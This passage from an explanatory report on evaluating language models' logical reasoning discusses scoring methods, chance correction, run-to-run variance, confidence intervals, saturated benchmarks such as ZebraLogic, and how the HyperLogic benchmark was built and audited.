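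GPT-5.2 had the highest index, 0.62, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 0.27. The paper interprets 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that a proof conflicts with the model's own judgement, but the logarithm in the index exaggerates small shares. Solving for the share of conflicting proofs gives about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for the other two.

### When the stated rule and the answers disagree

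A model that gives right answers but states the wrong rule may have guessed, copied, or used a rule that it can't put into words. People often use rules they can't state. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", and although few can state the rule for ordering adjectives, it would be unfair to conclude that they don't know it. This report defines rule comprehension by how answers respond to changes in the rule, so a poor explanation alone doesn't count against it.

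The close match between people's statements and their success in Hero's Journey doesn't resolve this objection. People solve such puzzles by deliberately looking for a pattern, which makes the pattern easy to report. A language model gains much of its ability from long training on examples, which is closer to how a speaker learns grammar.

The mismatch becomes evidence when the tester can rule out that the model simply lacks the words to describe the rule. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 for describing the compositional weapon rule, so it can describe rules of this general kind. It scored 0 for describing the conditional steps rule, and its efficient success was below that of random order, which suggests that it hadn't found the rule. Gemini's result on the override weapon task is harder to interpret. It never stated the rule, but its efficient success of 0.60 was well above the 0.36 expected from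 random order, so it may have copied well or used part of the rule without being able to describe it.

When a model answers the examples correctly but states the wrong rule, a tester can find out why by running the stated rule as a program on new cases and comparing the results with the model's own answers. The best cases are those where the true rule, the stated rule and copying from the examples each give a different answer. If the model's answers match the true rule, it can apply the rule but not state it correctly. If they match what copying would give, its earlier success is weak evidence that it had found the rule. If they match the stated rule, the model accurately described the rule it was using, and the earlier examples were too few to expose the error.

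An invalid proof is different, because the proof is itself the answer. A model that judges validity correctly but then writes an invalid proof has failed to justify its verdict, even if it reached that verdict by a method it didn't state.

When a model states the right rule but applies it badly, the tester can ask it to apply the rule to one new case at a time. If the model succeeds, it probably has trouble carrying out long tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi. If it fails even on single cases, it may have produced a correct description that it cannot use. The proof steps that models wrote and later rejected fit the first explanation better, since the models could identify the error when given the step alone.

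## Scoring the results and replacing a saturated test

The same answers can produce very different scores, depending on how a tester counts partly correct answers, guesses, unfinished runs and repeated attempts. These choices can change which of two models scores higher.

### Partial credit and chance

*LogiConBench*, a benchmark of logical consistency, gives a model two to five statements and tests it in two ways. In the yes-or-no task, each statement has a true or false label, and the model decides whether the labels contradict one another. In the listing task, the model must list every combination of labels without a contradiction. For example, the statements "Alice is kind" and "Alice is kind or tall" have three valid combinations: both are true, both are false, or only the second is true.

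Suppose a model lists just two of them. Its strict accuracy on this problem is zero. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining precision and recall, the two measures that InductionBench uses:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both listed combinations are valid, so precision is 1. The model found two of the three valid ones, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 92% on the yes-or-no task. On the listing task, its F1 averaged 0.79, but its strict accuracy was only 34%. Both scores are needed to see that about two in three answers were not fully right, but many of those were close.

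Guessing explains little of the gap between the two tasks. A guesser scores 50% on the yes-or-no task, and a common correction for this is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which turns GPT-5's 92% into 84%. In the listing task, four statements have 16 combinations of labels and 65,534 possible answers, so a guesser would almost never be right.

Comparing scores with chance matters more for weaker models. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 49% on the yes-or-no task, about the same as chance. It was right on 95% of the consistent sets and 2% of the inconsistent ones, so it was answering "consistent" almost every time.

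### Unfinished answers and repeated runs

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 text puzzles from an online forum, including riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles. The paper excludes runs that ended in an error from its accuracy scores, and warns that this inflates the scores of slow models, which time out more often on some puzzles than on others. Kimi K3 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.0%, but 26 of Kimi's runs failed and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If failed runs count as wrong, Kimi drops to 54.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 drops from 62.9% to 57.3%, which puts both behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be too harsh, since some failures may be connection errors.

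The grading method also affects scores. Exact matching against the reference answer accepted only 45% to 60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues finally scored as correct. A language model judged the rest. Replacing that judge with either of two others changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points, so the judge was a much smaller source of error than exact matching. Logic tests can often avoid the problem by asking for answers in a fixed form that a program can check.

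Scores also vary between runs. When two models repeated more than 200 of the puzzles with identical prompts, overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and 9 to 13 went from wrong to right.

Averages can be unstable too. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models on finding the root causes of failures. Three runs of one system scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while a competing system ranged from 66% to 71%, so a comparison based on one run of each could have favoured either. The paper separates two quantities:

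- A is the share of cases solved in at least one of three runs.
- U is the share solved in some runs but not all.

If A is the share of tasks a model solves at least once and U is the share it solves in some attempts but not all, then A − U is the share it solves every time. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised A by only 2 to 7 points but cut U from 32–36 points to 7 or 8. Scoring only each model's best attempt at each task would have missed most of the improvement.

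### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy. The test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 text and image prompts in groups of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each group has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

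Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, and they reached 100% when each group got several chances. When they had to be right consistently across a group, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict group scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time.

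Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. A score of 92.4% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails 7.6% of the easy questions people ask it.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. This ranking is weak evidence of logical ability, because 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Extra reasoning also helped much less on visual questions than on text questions.

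Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with recent AI successes, including AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A low score on a logic test therefore describes a model's performance under that test's conditions and is not evidence of a general inability to reason.

### When two scores differ by one problem

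Suppose a model gets 195 of 200 problems right, or 97.5%. Another 200 problems from the same generator might give a slightly different score, and a 95% interval shows roughly how different. The Wilson interval, which works well for scores near 100%, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96. With p = 0.975 and n = 200, it runs from 94.3% to 98.9%. For 196 right answers, it runs from 95.0% to 99.2%. The two intervals almost coincide, so the test cannot tell a model at 97.5% from one at 98%. With separate samples, a tester would need about 14,000 problems per model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

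If both models answer the same problems, the tester can make the comparison more sensitive by ignoring those that both got right or both got wrong. Even this can't distinguish a score of 195 from one of 196. If one model solved five problems that the other missed and missed four that the other solved, chance could easily produce that split.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a zero-width interval for a perfect score, even though 200 right answers don't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval for 200 right answers out of 200 starts at 98.1%. Neither formula accounts for mistakes in the answer key or for a prompt that happens to suit one model.

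### The older tests in 2026

In 2026 the leading models scored about this close together on several logic tests. *HyperLogic* reports the strict accuracy of three of them, at maximum reasoning effort, on the same 200 problems from each of seven older tests. Earlier sections covered three of these tests, ZebraLogic, SATBench and FOLIO. TruthQuest consists of truth-teller puzzles, and DivLogicEval, LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval contain questions about what follows from short texts.

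| Test | Largest gap | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| SATBench | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| FOLIO | 1.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| DivLogicEval | 3.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| LogicBench | 9.5 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 12.0 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

The models score within three points of each other on five of the seven tests. ZebraLogic, TruthQuest and SATBench are saturated. The best model in the 2025 study solved 81% of the ZebraLogic grids.

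Scores on FOLIO and DivLogicEval stop well short of 100%. This could be due to weaknesses that models share or to faulty labels. The audit of FOLIO found faulty labels in about 8% of the cases it checked. A tester should read some of the "wrong" answers before deciding that models can still improve on such a test.

### HyperLogic

Most generated tests turn a formula into text, and a model only has to recover that formula. *HyperLogic*, from Fudan University and Tencent, starts with text instead, because documents such as insurance policies and visa rules don't come with predefined variables, and choosing them is part of the problem.

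Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese. A group of AI agents then made these problems harder without solving them. One agent planned the changes, another rewrote the situation, another wrote the questions, and a reviewer checked the result against the plan. The changes added branches, irrelevant clues, alternative names for the same person, and questions about what would follow if a fact were different. The resulting Base set has 195 items, averaging 4.7 questions each.

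The researchers created the Hard set by making some Base items even harder. It has 100 items, each with one question. These items have far more possible situations, and the rules link the parts of each problem so tightly that a solver can't treat them separately. Some items ask for a set of clashing rules in which removing any one rule resolves the clash. SATBench's four conditions about Carol, Bob and Alice form such a set.

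Two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5, independently translated each finished item into a formal model. Solvers then computed the answers. To find errors in the translations, a checking program looked for two kinds of situation:

- The formal model allows a situation that the text forbids, so the translation has left out a rule.
- Removing one constraint allows a situation that the text also allows, so that constraint was too strict. For example, the text might require at least one of two managers to sign, while the translation requires exactly one. Without that constraint, both can sign, which the text permits.

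A human logic expert reviewed the evidence with help from another agent. The researchers released an item only when the two corrected translations gave the same answers.

The audit shows why agreement between two models is not enough. Of the questions on which the two translations gave the same answer, 27.0% needed corrections to both translations, and another 14.3% had ambiguous text. When the answers differed, usually only one translation was wrong.

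Seven models took the test three times each at their highest reasoning settings. A Base item counts as solved only if the model answers every question in it correctly. The table gives average percentages. In the last two columns, models could write and run code, first without and then with a library for logical modelling.

| Model | Base items | Base questions | Hard, no tools | Hard, code | Hard, code and library |
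|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6 | 92.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2 | 88.9 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5 | 82.9 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8 | 81.2 | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6 | 73.2 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |

All seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the students' original problems. On Base, their scores spanned 33 points, although their ranking depends partly on the scoring method. For example, Kimi is five points ahead of Grok on whole items but slightly behind on single questions.

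GLM's score is also low partly because it did not finish some runs. In 99 of 585 runs, it reached its output limit of 131,000 tokens without a usable answer and lost every question in the item. It solved about 55% of the items in the runs it finished.

GPT-5.6 Sol's Base score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points between runs. That excludes the uncertainty from having just 195 items, about six points either way, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.4-point lead over Claude is not secure. Both models lead the rest by at least 16 points. They also wrote the translations behind the answer key, so any misreading they shared and the expert missed would raise their scores. The audit reduces this risk but can't remove it.

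GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 came out after the models in this comparison, so the Base scores may already understate what the best systems can do.

### What missed cases say about the errors

Many *HyperLogic* questions ask for every possible case or for the number of cases. Another language model sorted the wrong answers by cause. For six of the seven models tested, the most common error was leaving out valid cases (41% to 50% of errors), while including invalid cases accounted for 12% to 18%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out valid cases accounted for 23% of errors and including invalid ones for 27%. Misreading a rule or condition accounted for 12% to 26% of errors across all seven models.

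The researchers conclude that models are much better at reading the rules than at keeping track of everything the rules allow. This is plausible, because a model that lists four of six valid cases has applied the rules correctly to those four and may have ended its search too soon. Claude's reasoning traces fit this explanation. On the hardest third of the items, its median trace was 73,400 tokens for right answers and 9,500 for wrong ones. GLM's traces, however, were slightly longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so it was not generally stopping too soon.

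The categories also overlap. A model that reads "at least one manager signs" as "exactly one" will leave out the case where both sign, and someone who sees only the final list would call this a missed case. A better test of comprehension would give the model one case at a time and ask whether the rules allow it. If the model accepts the cases it had left out, its search was incomplete, but if it rejects them, it has probably misread a rule.

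### Does solving by code count?

Without tools, no model solved more than 16% of the Hard items. Letting them run code raised scores by 17 to 40 points. Most of their programs were plain Python that tried many combinations and kept those that satisfied the rules.

As with the deep logic circuits, a right answer obtained this way is good evidence that the model can state the rules correctly, but not that it can carry out the search itself. It also counts towards rule comprehension, because changing a rule would change the program and its answer.

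Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, separated translating clues from solving puzzles on ZebraLogic's grids. A model translated each clue into one of eight forms, and a solver found the solution. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved 52.7% of the grids alone and 82.6% with the solver. On the largest grids its score rose from 0% to 47.5%, so it could translate all the clues for many puzzles that it couldn't solve alone. But the researchers had designed the eight forms in advance, which spared the model much of the modelling that *HyperLogic* requires.

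When the solver also reported whether the model's translation had no solution or several, the overall score rose to 84.9%. This feedback is useful because every puzzle has exactly one solution, but it also reveals mistakes that the model had not detected. A test of comprehension should report results with and without this feedback.

Even with code, the best score on Hard was 57.0%. If incomplete search were the only obstacle, using a computer should have removed most of the errors, so some of the remaining ones probably come from wrong translations. Others may come from programs that exceeded the three-hour time limit. The extra library helped five models and hurt two, perhaps because using it correctly is a separate skill.

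The software around a model can change its score. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup and 62.7% with a neutral one on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Evaluators who let a model use tools should therefore list the tools, the time limit and the surrounding software, and report the score without tools alongside.

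### Replacing a test

A public test gradually becomes training material, as SATBench has. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles, using a solver to check each step. They rewarded steps that followed from the clues and added something new, and penalized contradictions. Accuracy on ZebraLogic rose by up to 49.7 points. The models may well have become better at logic, but their scores no longer measure how well they handle unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

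Fresh problems solve only part of this, because a generator with a secret random seed can produce grids that no model has seen but that are still of a familiar kind. To test extrapolation again, the tester has to introduce something that training is unlikely to have covered, such as new rules, a new sampler or a new form of question. Making the grids larger may be enough for a while. Skaisgiris and colleagues added 400 larger grids, the largest of which have eight houses and ten attributes, or about 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements.

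Tests written by people can instead use puzzles' publication dates. Sharma and colleagues set aside 254 puzzles published after the training cutoffs of six of their nine models, and new ones keep appearing on the forum. They consider this check useful but not decisive, because newer puzzles may also be harder or easier than older ones.

Private test problems stay useful longer than public ones. Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of their prompts, so outsiders can see what the test is like while the rest stay private. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the problems to the company that runs it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a possible remedy, a pilot that ran private tests inside cryptographically secure environments.

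A tester should stop using a test to rank leading models when their intervals overlap and most of their remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key. The test can still be useful for smaller models, and for checking that a new version of a model hasn't become worse at tasks the old one did reliably. Before switching, the tester should run the old and new tests on the same models, as *HyperLogic* does with its original problems and the harder versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score next year comes from the models or from the change of test.
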